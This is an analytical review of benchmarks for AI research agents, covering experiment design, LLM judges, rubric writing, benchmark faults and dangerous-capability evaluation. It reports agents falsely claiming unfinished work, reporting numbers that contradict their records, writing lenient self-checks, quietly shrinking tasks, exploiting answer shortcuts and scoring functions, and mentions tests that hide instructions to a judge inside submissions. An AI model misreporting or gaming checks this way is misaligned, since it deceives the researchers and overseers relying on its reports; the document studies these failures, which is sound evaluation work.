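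An agent can also earn partial credit for design without running an experiment. Kon and colleagues noticed that models in OpenHands often did this by writing plausible answers, which earned them partial credit for implementation too. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 20.6% on design and 9.3% on execution in OpenHands, but 6.4% on design and 25.2% on execution in IterativeAgent, a scaffold built to stop agents from finishing early. The model was the same, so much of the difference must come from the scaffold.

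### A new method for a fixed comparison

For ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues took five papers that had won special recognition at conferences in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code. The agent has to invent a method that beats the strongest remaining baseline, and ResearchGym doesn't compare the agent's idea with the original one. One of the papers is about continual learning, where a model has to learn new things without forgetting old ones. Each paper has several sub-tasks, one of which is the main one. The 39 sub-tasks across the five papers usually test the method on different datasets.

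OpenAI's GPT-5 made three attempts at each paper, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average and beat the strongest baseline on the main sub-task in only one of the 15 attempts. That attempt, on explaining a model's predictions from time series, also beat the original paper's method.

The agent's win depends on how the metrics are combined. On one version of the paper's metric, the agent scored 0.589, against 0.448 for the baseline and 0.463 for the paper's method. On the other version, it scored 0.525, below both the baseline (0.573) and the paper's method (0.602). The 11.5% improvement that Garikaparthi and colleagues report is the average of a 31% gain and an 8% loss relative to the baseline. A researcher would have to decide which version mattered more before claiming that the new method was better, but the agent didn't have to because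 the benchmark averages the two results.

Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with an expert's idea in place of its own. They gave it a short description of the removed method's main idea, without code or settings. The stepping-stone and execution-only views make opposite predictions about a comparison close to this one. In the next table, 1 means that the agent matched the original paper's result on the main sub-task.

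| Subject | Average of three attempts | Best of three attempts | With the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Text processing for materials science | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Matching images with text | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Explaining predictions from time series | 0.64 | 1.07 | No valid result |
| Stored experience for reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.02 |

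No attempt with the hint beat the baseline. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that poor execution held the agent back more than a lack of ideas. In their clearest case, the reinforcement-learning paper, the agent's plan showed that it understood the hint, which was to generate artificial experience for training, but its generator never produced any. The agent scored 71, compared with 4,101 for the original method.

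The other results are less clear. In materials science, the hint raised the score well above the best unaided attempt, so a better idea did help there. If missing results count as zero, the average score across the five papers was 0.53 with the hint and 0.39 without it, but scores varied so much between attempts that this difference could be due to chance. The hint replaced only the agent's choice of method, since people had already chosen the datasets, metrics and baselines. The experiment could therefore detect whether an agent carries out a given method badly, but not whether it also chooses bad datasets.

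When agents did choose the method, they showed little variety. In more than 20 attempts at the continual-learning paper, every method combined small trainable additions to the model with a penalty for changing what it had already learned. Garikaparthi and colleagues suspect that the baselines in the supplied code often influenced the choice. For the materials-science paper, the original researchers built a new dataset from thousands of documents they had collected, while the agents always used rules that match patterns in text.

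Agents also often started improving a method without checking that they could reproduce the baseline. In four attempts to have AI systems produce papers autonomously, Trehan and Chopra saw hypotheses tested on a baseline that performed far below published levels. In the made-up study, if method B should lose 4 points of accuracy but loses 15 because of a bug, A will beat it easily, and the comparison won't show which method forgets less.

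Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher of April 2026 divided the work in a similar way. Anthropic supplied the problem and the metric, and several agents proposed methods. The problem was how to better train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, which is an AI alignment problem. Kirgis and colleagues class the project with tasks that have a fixed, narrow metric, because it compared methods by the trained model's performance. The agents did better than the human researchers in a limited comparison, so agents can propose useful hypotheses when people have already settled how to judge them.

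### Following a scientist's direction

Lee and colleagues asked ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. The resulting 15 tasks come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. For each task, the scientist also wrote down what a successful follow-up must show. The agent receives the original paper with its code and data, a list of things that must stay fixed, and all of the scientist's conditions for success.

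About half of the tasks leave the choice of experiment to the agent. In one, the agent has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless. The task has no single metric to improve, so the agent has to decide which experiments to run.

Nine agents each attempted all 15 tasks, with no time limit and up to five rounds of review and improvement. A submission is valid only if it meets every condition in three groups, which cover honesty, completeness, and the scientist's standard for success. None of the 135 submissions was valid, and 114 failed the honesty check. GPT-6 Astra passed that check on 11 of the 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six, and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents failed it on every paper.

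Missing one condition is enough to fail, so an agent can score zero while meeting most of the conditions. GPT-6 Astra met 83.6% of the conditions on completeness and success. If a task had 20 such conditions and the agent had an independent 83.6% chance of meeting each, it would meet all 20 in only about 3% of attempts. Required files or records were missing or inadequate in 128 submissions, the most common shortfall, while 83 missed the scientist's scientific targets. GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the highest-scoring agent, so it may have favoured its own work.

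The honesty failures are harder to excuse. In 68 submissions, the agent claimed to have finished work that it hadn't done, and in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records. Some of these false claims may have come from poor checking rather than an intention to deceive. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked the finished runs against the launcher's list instead of the original plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs had never started.

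Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts and found overly lenient checking in 58. In 34, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and reported the shortfall instead of fixing it. In 21, it quietly reduced the task, for instance by running fewer experiments or by choosing an easier comparison, which is a design decision.

### Two unpublished papers and six days

Kirgis and colleagues developed shadow evaluations partly because they distrust peer review as a test of AI-written papers. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that gets in. In a shadow evaluation, the graders have already spent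 months working on the same question.

The two questions came from papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public:

- The Personas paper asks whether people can break a language model's personality into separate traits, measure them, and control them by changing the model's weights (the numbers that it learns in training).
- The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, but not when the data change harmlessly. It also had to explain why the design suits this type of model in particular.

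The original authors wrote the research questions without hinting at promising approaches. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, with $3,000 of model use, additional GPU credit, and full internet access. It could start helper agents and have AI tools review its drafts. Kirgis and colleagues extended the original 120-hour limit by 24 hours because the agents had rated their own submitted drafts below the standard for acceptance. The team also worked around a fault in the scaffold and, at the end, asked for a clearer rewrite, but gave no advice on either research question.

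The agents did all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty rented machines and produced complete papers. The original authors were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. One reviewer also found an interesting minor result in the Personas paper: a model can learn the style of a misaligned model without its harmful behaviour.

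Both authors nevertheless rejected the papers. On the conference's 1-to-6 scale, David Africa gave the Personas paper a 2 ("Reject") and Viet Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper a 1 ("Strong Reject"). Africa's lowest mark was for clarity and Nguyen's was for quality, both 1 out of 4. The highest mark in either review was a 3, for the originality of the Personas paper. Most of their criticisms concern one of the five decisions.

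| Decision | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A reasonable start, but the hypotheses became narrower and less interesting as the agent discarded each one | A reasonable start, but the recommended alarm closely resembled existing methods |
| Datasets | Small collections of text for five apparently hand-picked traits, with little explanation | Mostly artificial changes to the data, with too few real ones |
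| Metrics | The share of words typical of a trait, which training on text full of those words would raise anyway | No specific objection |
| Baselines | No comparison with a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions | The agent's own version of a rival method, although the original code was public |
| Success criteria | Results that described the traits without showing what anyone could do with them | A few failed attempts, which the agent took as proof that no attempt could succeed |

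Nguyen considered the last of these the most serious. The agent had tried several signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. A researcher can publish a negative result, but to claim that something is impossible she needs a proof or a much wider search. The agent's experiments ran correctly and its numbers supported a narrower claim, so better code would not have fixed the paper.

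The agent did make at least one good decision about baselines. In the Personas run, after an early AI review rejected its draft, the agent compared its method with a rival that had the same training budget. The result overturned its main claim, and the agent reported this.

### Why the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five recurring failures. The first was poor judgement about what makes research publishable. The agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the tests failed, even though the tests were too weak to show much. Since they started with their most ambitious ideas, this left them with the least interesting ones.

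The agents also responded uncreatively to problems with the research design. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, whereas a human researcher with the same reviews might have looked for a better dataset or a stronger test of the original idea.

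In a related failure, the agents rarely returned to an earlier point and started again. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, then spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that the approach couldn't work. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

The agents also managed their resources badly. Both could check their remaining time and money at any time, yet both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text about people, who work much more slowly. Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions. They ignored rules about how long to explore, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have led to rejection.

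Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the causes. Some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into an early belief or reasoned badly. The distinction matters for improving the agents, because telling an agent to restart after a bad review might help if it is stuck on an early belief but not if it has no better idea.

To check whether the model or scaffold had caused these problems, the team repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold. This agent had the opposite budget problem and spent all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It tried many hypotheses and had used most of its budget by the time it began testing one at a larger scale. Kirgis and colleagues again judged the experiments too small and found no new contribution. But the agent did find and use a real dataset that had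 changed over time, an improvement on the heavily artificial data in the first run.

### How much two rejections can show

Two papers are a very small sample. Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators how likely the agent was to write a paper that the original authors would at least weakly accept. The median answer was 30%. If each paper had that chance, both would still be rejected 49% of the time, so the count alone should hardly change anyone's estimate. The reviews are more informative because they show that the papers failed by a wide margin and for similar reasons. Even so, two questions can't show how agents would do on research in general, and Kirgis and colleagues accept that the results might not apply to more routine questions.

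The graders weren't neutral. They were collaborators on the study, they knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa commented that the agent had missed the point of his own paper, though he said he wouldn't put this in a real review. A different approach could miss that point and still be good. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were clearly poor, and they have released the reviews and much of the material behind them so that other experts can judge. Many of the criticisms also don't depend on the graders' preferences. For example, counting cheerful words is a weak test of a model trained on cheerful text.

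The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections without having worked on the questions, which gives those objections some independent support. But Kirgis and colleagues admit that both papers were bad, so they can't tell whether these reviewers recognise quality or reject nearly everything.

Better elicitation might have produced better papers. The fault in OpenClaw forced the agent to restart its session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. Earlier trial runs with the model's reasoning turned off had gone much worse, which shows that the setup can make a large difference. The team also couldn't properly test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

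Kirgis and colleagues have reasonable replies to most of these objections. The two runs were about equally poor despite the different numbers of restarts, and the second model, which ran in its own scaffold, had most of the same problems. The agents didn't run out of money or computing power in the main experiments, and the graders objected more to the choice of experiments than to their number. A simple fault in the setup is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a scaffold designed for research, or a newer model, could still do much better.

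A comparison with people under the same conditions would also help. The original authors had months, and a good researcher given six days to answer one of these questions might fail too. She would probably fail differently, for example by handing in an unfinished study of a good dataset, but the experiment did not test this. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit. A team with the opposite expectation might have chosen other questions or interpreted the logs differently.

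The shadow evaluations fit the execution-only view's prediction that agents would complete experiments that can't answer the question. ResearchGym seems to be evidence against this view, since its agents often failed to finish at all. But the two studies are hard to compare. ResearchGym tested GPT-5, an older model, with $10 per attempt, while the shadow evaluations tested Opus 4.8 with $3,000 per paper. ResearchGym also fixed most of the design, which left less for the agent to get wrong. One plausible explanation is that execution was the main obstacle for older agents, and design problems became more visible once agents could finish their experiments.

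### Whether design and execution scores rise together

If design and execution improve together across models, a high replication score is at least some evidence of better design. EXP-Bench scores the same agents on both, which allows a rough check. Across the seven agents in its table, design scores have a correlation of 0.13 with execution scores and 0.68 with implementation scores. With so few agents, the 95% confidence intervals for both correlations include zero.

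The results also depend heavily on individual models. Among the five models tested in OpenHands, the correlation between design and execution scores is 0.46, but it becomes −0.91 without DeepSeek-R1, which did badly at everything. These figures can't show how design and execution are related, and the design scores mostly measure agreement with a published paper.

More recently, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) built the 75 tasks in *ARE-bench* from real sessions in which researchers had worked with AI agents on their own projects. Each task is one request from the middle of a session, such as repairing a failed experiment, and the agent gets the project's files as they were at that point. The researcher has usually made many of the decisions already, and the agent has to respect them. Any valid solution passes the grading checklist, even if it differs from the original agent's.

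The strongest of seven models, GPT-6.1 Sol, met every item on the checklist in 66.2% of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 56.9%, and the other five stayed below 40%. Much of the difficulty came from having to respect earlier decisions. Three models passed about 69% of tasks when Lin and colleagues checked only the requested output and general good practice, but between 28% and 40% when the checklist also covered requirements from the earlier conversation and the existing files. In one repair task, two attempts got a stalled training run going again, and both would have passed a test that only checked whether the code ran. But one of them had also changed how the program handled coordinates and calculated errors, so it was no longer training the model that the reference paper described.

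Lin and colleagues sort the tasks into seven stages of research, and design and execution were among the three hardest for every model. The best and worst models were 35.8 points apart on design and 37.4 on execution. These similar gaps are consistent with the two abilities rising together, but they don't show that the same models did well at both. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best overall score but didn't lead on design. Kimi K3 came third on coding and last on writing, so ability at one stage can be a poor guide to ability at another.

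A model that writes nearly all of a paper's code correctly can still fail most of the requests that researchers make in the middle of a project. Qwen reports that its model Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0% on PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the code. On ARE-bench, the same model came fourth of seven and completed fewer than 40% of the tasks. The two percentages aren't on the same scale, since PaperBench gives partial credit and ARE-bench passes a task only if every item is met. Many of the ARE-bench tasks also don't involve design.

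## Whether models can write and check success criteria

Even when agents design their own experiments, people usually decide what counts as success. Lee and colleagues had scientists write the conditions for each follow-up paper, and a human author gave the final verdict in the shadow evaluations. Language models do much of the grading in other benchmarks, but that does not show they can set the criteria too.

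Applying a success criterion, writing one and noticing that one is wrong are three different abilities, and grading requires only the first. Suppose the criterion for the made-up study of forgetting is "A's net fall in accuracy is smaller than B's". Applying it means reading the results, 2 points for A and 4 for B, and marking the criterion as met. Writing it means deciding that net fall is the right metric and that B with its published settings is the right comparison. Noticing that it is wrong means seeing that nobody tuned B, or that A's newly correct answers offset most of its losses, and a grader could apply the criterion correctly without seeing either fault.

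### Applying a given criterion

Starace and colleagues built a separate test, JudgeEval, to find out how well a language model could grade PaperBench submissions. It contains partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from a small development set. The team wrote some of the replications from scratch and made others by modifying the original authors' code. They then graded every leaf of each rubric by hand and measured how closely a model's grades matched theirs.

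The measure is the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is precision, the share of the leaves passed by the judge that people also passed, and R is recall, the share of the leaves passed by people that the judge also passed. A perfect judge would score 1.

| Judge | All leaves | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | None |
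| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |

PaperBench uses o3-mini to grade submissions for its main results, as it was almost as accurate as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. Starace and colleagues estimate that a human expert would cost about $1,200 per paper.

PaperBench's judge did best on Result Match leaves and worst on Code Development leaves, which makes sense because comparing an output with a stated finding is easier than spotting a bug by reading code. But the best agent of 2025 earned nearly all its credit on Code Development leaves, so PaperBench, and especially its Code-Dev variant, relied on the judge most for the type of leaf it graded worst.

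The o3-mini judge agreed with people on about 83% of leaves. How much the errors matter depends on whether the judge wrongly passes leaves or wrongly fails them. If a judge wrongly fails 17% of the leaves that should pass and wrongly passes 17% of those that should fail, and all leaves have equal weight, a submission that deserves 40% would get about 43%, but one that deserves 5% would get about 20%. The o3-mini judge can't have wrongly passed leaves this often in bad submissions, because several agents scored zero on Result Match leaves. It evidently made fewer mistakes when there was no output to assess.

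The judge also succeeds partly because people had divided the rubrics finely. When Starace and colleagues merged the lower branches, so that the judge had to grade several requirements at once, grading one submission became ten times cheaper and the score barely changed, but in other cases the merged rubrics worked badly. The team hasn't tested the judge on submissions designed to fool it, which matters more now that METR has caught models exploiting scoring functions.

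Judges have a harder job on Replica, where they compare whole attempts instead of ticking off leaves. Falck and colleagues paid 20 people who had or were working towards a PhD to rank attempts at the same task from best to worst, and collected 117 rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.30 means that two rankings put 65% of pairs in the same order. Random rankings would agree on 50%.

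| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the judge with a rubric for the task | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two runs of the judge with general instructions | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| The judge with a rubric and a person | 0.19 | 59.5% |
| The judge with general instructions and a person | 0.15 | 57.5% |

Falck and colleagues conclude that their judge reliably captures human taste, which seems too strong because its agreement with people was less than ten percentage points above chance. But people agreed with each other on only 65% of pairs, so no judge could have matched all of them. The tasks were also unusually hard to judge, since Falck and colleagues picked those where the two versions of the judge disagreed most. Agreement with people may well be higher on ordinary tasks.

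In PaperBenchX, a program checks the requirements that can be checked automatically, such as units and numerical tolerances, and GPT-5.6 Sol judges those that need knowledge of the field. Wu and colleagues test this system with deliberately damaged submissions. For example, they corrupt a single figure to see whether only the leaves that depend on it lose marks, or hide instructions to the judge in a submission's report. These tests are useful for the faults they imitate, but the paper doesn't report how often the judge agrees with human experts. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the ten agents tested, so it graded its own work, and it came fourth.

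### Writing a rubric

Starace and colleagues also tried having models write PaperBench's rubrics. In 2025 they reported that models such as o1 were excellent at helping people understand and summarise a paper, but struggled to write a reliable rubric from start to finish, even after much work on the prompts. The models' rubrics were so complex that people found them hard to review and improve. Newer models may do better. Writing rubrics is difficult for people too, and the team had trouble training others to write them to its standard.

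Comparing a model's rubric with a human one isn't enough to show whether the model's is good because, as Starace and colleagues point out, a paper can have many equally valid rubrics. The choice of rubric can still decide which agent wins. The small rubric for the forgetting paper gives methods, comparison and finding weights of 2, 1 and 2, and the agent whose script crashed beat the agent that retuned B by 50% to 47%. With weights of 1, 2 and 2, it would lose by 40% to 53%. The first set of weights suits somebody who cares most about correct code, and the second suits somebody who cares most about completed experiments.

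Rubric writers can instead check whether a rubric ranks attempts as experts would, as Falck and colleagues did, or whether it gives suitable scores to attempts of known quality, as Wu and colleagues did.

For Replica, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task from a short set of instructions that people wrote. It doesn't see the original figure, because Falck and colleagues wanted the rubric to capture the paper's claims rather than details such as the range of an axis. Each rubric covers the same five points:

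- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment really tests what the paper describes
- whether the agent used its time and hardware well
- whether it followed its instructions and didn't cheat

The judge, which does see the original figure, scores each point from 0 to 1, and the final score is the average. People decided what makes a good replication and weighted all five points equally, while Claude worked out what each point means for a particular figure. Claude's part still requires understanding the paper, but it is a much smaller task than writing success criteria from scratch.

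Claude's rubrics mostly made the judge more consistent. The two versions of the judge used the same model, but one had a rubric for the task and the other had the same general instructions for every task. With the rubrics, two runs of the judge agreed on 83% of pairs instead of 73%, while agreement with people rose by only two percentage points. Consistency helps in training, where random variation in the scores can hide real differences between attempts, but a consistent judge can still repeat the same mistake every time.

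Wu and colleagues had experts in each field write the PaperBenchX rubrics, which contain 3,168 requirements. An expert first carries out the experiment, then writes down the evidence needed for each requirement, its tolerance and its weight. To calibrate the rubric, the expert uses it to score a successful attempt, a partly successful one and an invalid one, and revises it if unsupported claims earn credit or sound work is denied credit. Two other experts then review the whole task. Building and checking a task took about ten hours of expert work on average, compared with several weeks for a PaperBench rubric.

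Calibration can expose a bad rubric that looks reasonable. For the study of forgetting, an expert could prepare one experiment that tunes both methods equally and another that tunes only method A. If both experiments got full marks, the rubric would be missing a requirement about tuning. But the expert has to know that unequal tuning is a flaw before she can prepare the second experiment, and a model would need the same knowledge to calibrate its own rubric.

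### Criteria for a question without a known answer

All of these rubrics describe experiments that somebody has already done, which makes them much easier to write. A finished paper contains the claims, the numbers and the steps that produced them. Its authors can confirm that a requirement is correct, and a reference experiment can show that full marks are possible. The model that writes Replica's rubrics can read the rest of the paper even without the original figure.

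A rubric written before anyone has compared A with B can't include "A's net fall in accuracy is smaller than B's", because this may be false. It needs requirements that a sound experiment would meet whatever the outcome, such as giving both methods the same number of trial runs. It should also reward good designs that its writer didn't think of. If the rubric requires the standard exam, an agent that tests the model on real users' requests will lose marks for what may be a better choice of dataset. But requiring only "a suitable dataset" moves most of the difficulty from the writer to the judge, who has to decide what is suitable.

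People can write criteria of this kind, as the scientists who worked with Lee and colleagues did, though those scientists were experts following up their own papers. There is much less evidence on models, because Falck and colleagues never checked Replica's judge against people on the twenty variations that had no published results.

### Models that generate whole evaluations

Some researchers have models write the test cases as well. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) starts from recommended practices in fields such as teaching. For each practice, GPT-4o-mini writes a scenario of about 100 words that shows somebody failing to follow it but doesn't name it. If the practice is timely feedback, the scenario might describe a teacher who takes weeks to return students' work. The model then turns the scenarios into multiple-choice questions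 and dialogues.

This method largely avoids the problem of not knowing the correct answer, because the model writes each scenario to violate a particular practice and the benchmark's builders know which one. They also rely on existing guidelines for what counts as good teaching. Automatic filters reject scenarios that have the wrong length, repeat an earlier one or reveal the answer, and experts review some of the remaining scenarios. The experts saw no systematic difference in quality between scenarios written by GPT-4o-mini and those written by the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.

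The filters catch problems with form better than problems with substance. A scenario of the right length can still violate two practices at once, which would make the question ambiguous. The filters also reduced coverage, because six of the 42 teaching practices never yielded an acceptable scenario and the builders left them out. If those practices are harder to describe in a short scenario, the benchmark under-represents a type of teaching skill.

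*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses a pipeline called BLOOM to generate conversations that test for a given behaviour. A model proposes 15 scenarios for each behaviour, with instructions and tools, and a judge scores how strongly the behaviour appears in the resulting conversation. Another model, given the behaviour's rubric, then proposes five changes to each conversation, some meant to push the judge's score across a threshold and others meant to make no difference. The model under test must predict the judge's score after a change.

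In BLOOM, people chose the number of scenarios and the threshold, while models wrote the scenarios and the changes. The judge's score is the answer key, so a model does well if it predicts that score, whether or not the judge is right about the behaviour. This may be acceptable for training a model to make such predictions, which is the purpose of the pipeline's data. An evaluation of the behaviour itself would also need evidence that the judge can recognise it, such as a comparison with human grades like JudgeEval's.

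### Noticing that a criterion is wrong

CORE-Bench shows that faulty criteria can easily escape notice, even when people have run every paper's code themselves. After agents began to score near the maximum, Nadgir and colleagues re-examined the 45 test tasks on the Hard level. Nicholas Carlini, who had submitted a run with Claude Code, had already found some grading errors by hand.

| Fault | Tasks affected | Example or explanation |
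|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer in the key | 1 | The question asks for the highest value on an axis, but the key has the lowest |
| Mistaken or unclear question | 3 | The question asks for accuracy on a test dataset without saying which one |
| Faulty grading | 7 | The grader accepts the rounded number in a figure but not the exact number in the output |
| Impossible or unstable task | 4 | The code needs data from a web address that no longer works |
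| Shortcut | 20 | The answer is already in a file that comes with the code |

Of the 45 tasks, 31 had an error or a shortcut, and four of those had both. Most of these faults were hard to find earlier because agents used to get stuck installing the software, before they could use a shortcut or give a correct answer that the grader would reject.

The team had GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 do much of the log reading, using a tool called Docent. The models looked for correct solutions that had been marked wrong, and for tasks marked right even though the agent hadn't reproduced the paper properly or had done the wrong calculation. In all tasks, they also looked for answers that an agent could read from an existing file. People chose what the models should look for, and checked every task that the models flagged and every task that an agent had failed.

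People also made the final decisions. In some runs, for example, an agent skipped most of a paper's code and ran only the part it needed for the answer. Nadgir and colleagues accepted this and left the task unchanged. If an agent could copy the answer from an old results file, they removed or changed the task. Both shortcuts save the agent work, so the log alone isn't enough to tell which one is cheating. That depends on what CORE-Bench should measure, and the team decided it should measure getting a result by running code.

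One question asks which line in a plot is highest at a certain point. The code had given the same answer in all three original runs. When several agents got the question wrong without making any visible mistake, the team ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied. The agents' failures led to this discovery only because someone suspected the answer key instead of the agents.

Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that log analysis finds only the kinds of fault that people tell the models to look for, and that some faults appear only in particular runs. When the team built a companion set of tasks, mostly from new fields such as physics and engineering, 24 tasks remained after a first round of checks. Later runs exposed more errors, and the team removed five of the 24.

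The corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks. The team removed 16 of the original tasks, repaired 15 and added 10. Claude Opus 4.6 completed all 39 in CORE-Agent, the scaffold that came with the original benchmark, and several other agents missed only one. Shortcuts therefore don't explain why the best agents score so highly. The old criteria contained many errors, but correcting them didn't change the conclusion that agents can reproduce this kind of paper.

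### How well agents check their own answers

Nadgir and colleagues also studied why agents still fail on v1.1 by running three models in several scaffolds and using GPT-5.5 to classify the 56 failures by cause. The largest group, 18 failures, involved a wrong metric or computation. In one case, GPT-5.4 correctly calculated four versions of a measure but reported the wrong one. The question specified which version to report, so GPT-5.4 failed to apply a criterion it had been given. This case doesn't show whether it would have chosen a sensible metric itself.

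The scaffold had a large effect on these errors. Fourteen of the 18 happened in CORE-Agent, although Claude Opus 4.6 made none there. In one task, Opus 4.6 used an image model to read the answer from a plot. The image model named the wrong group, but Opus 4.6 checked this against its own calculation and corrected it. In another task in the same scaffold, when the link to its data was broken, GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from a different experiment.

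Agents were poor at saying when they had succeeded. Nadgir and colleagues gave five agents five more attempts at the benchmark and asked for their confidence at the end of each task. The agents passed 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32.1%. More seriously, their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Adding about 60 points to each estimate would therefore correct the average, but it wouldn't help a user tell which answers were right. Confidence fell when more of an agent's commands had produced errors, but the number of errors had no relation to whether the final answer was correct.

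There were few failures to distinguish from successes, and asking an agent a question at the end of a task is a crude way to find out what it knows about its work. But an agent that disagrees with an answer key has to judge whether its answer or the key is more likely to be wrong, and the confidence these agents reported would not have helped them do that.

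## Untested judgments in building a dangerous-capability evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can enable serious harm, for example by helping somebody break into a hospital's computers. Building one involves the same five decisions as any other experiment, plus choices rarely found in machine-learning papers, such as whose behaviour the test should imitate and what can safely stand in for the real harm.

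Official guidance covers these choices unevenly. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency, deals mostly with the early ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. That document gives detailed advice on running existing tests but does not cover how to build a new evaluation or how to interpret the results, though those steps arguably need the most judgement.

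### The harm, the actor and the ability

NIST advises developers to begin with a threat profile, which describes who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, the tasks where the model could help, and the resulting harm. One ability may need several profiles. For example, a criminal gang and a state would use a tool for finding software flaws differently.

Suppose a gang with little technical skill wants to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. It has to get into the network, take control of the important systems, and collect the money without being caught. The chance given below for each step is made up and applies only if the earlier steps have succeeded.

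| | Getting in | Taking control | Collecting the money | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 40% | 5% | 50% | 1% |
| Model helps with getting in | 80% | 5% | 50% | 2% |
| Model helps with taking control | 40% | 40% | 50% | 8% |

An evaluation of how well the model helps people get into a network would find a large effect, a doubling from 40% to 80%, but it would miss the step that matters most for this gang, which is taking control of the network. A state's hackers can already do that, so the model's help with it might add very little for them. The right ability to test therefore depends on the actor, and an evaluator who starts from "hacking ability" in general has not decided which actor to evaluate for.

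The International Network recommends writing down exactly what a test measures and leaves out, and measuring each component separately. This prevents some confusion, but evaluators still need to know how gangs work to choose the right component, and NIST warns that such expertise may be scarce or closely guarded.

### A safe stand-in

Evaluators can't attack a real hospital, so they might build a mock network for the model to break into instead. In its advice on testing a model's safeguards, NIST says a stand-in task should be at least as easy as causing the real harm, and the reasoning applies more widely. A model that fails to break into a mock network easier than a hospital's would probably fail at the hospital too, but failure on a harder network shows very little.

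A stand-in task can be easier than the real one in some ways and harder in others. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with the kind of work involved in producing a virus. Their randomised trial had 153 participants with almost no laboratory experience, who attempted five separate tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

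The trial was easier than a real attempt because the participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one project. But they had to stop after eight weeks, couldn't ask anyone for help, and weren't allowed to study between sessions. A determined group could take a year and consult an expert, so low success in the trial doesn't prove that such a group would fail.

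Automatic grading can also distort the choice. The International Network warns that it pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. A program can easily check whether a model read a secret file on the mock network, but not whether the gang would have known what to do next.

### The comparison group

Hong and colleagues let both groups use the internet but gave only one access to language models, so the difference between the groups measures what the models added to an ordinary search. Comparing the group that had language models with people who had no information at all would have been much less useful, since a real novice can search the web.

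Choosing a baseline is harder for a developer about to release a new model. NIST recommends measuring the additional risk compared with tools that people already have, including existing models. Suppose 10% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, 14% with last year's model, and 15% with the new one. The new model makes success 1.5 times as likely as the internet alone does, but only 1.07 times as likely as last year's model does. The first ratio includes the increase in risk from earlier AI models, so only the second measures what this release would add.

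An evaluator who uses only the smaller figure can miss risk that builds up over several releases. If each release makes success 1.07 times as likely as the one before, no single release looks important, but ten of them almost double the risk. The evaluator could report both comparisons, but would still have to decide which one should determine whether the company releases the model.

Evaluators often do a poor job of comparing AI systems with people, even outside this field. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) checked 115 human baselines against a list of recommended practices and found shortcomings in how evaluators obtain them.

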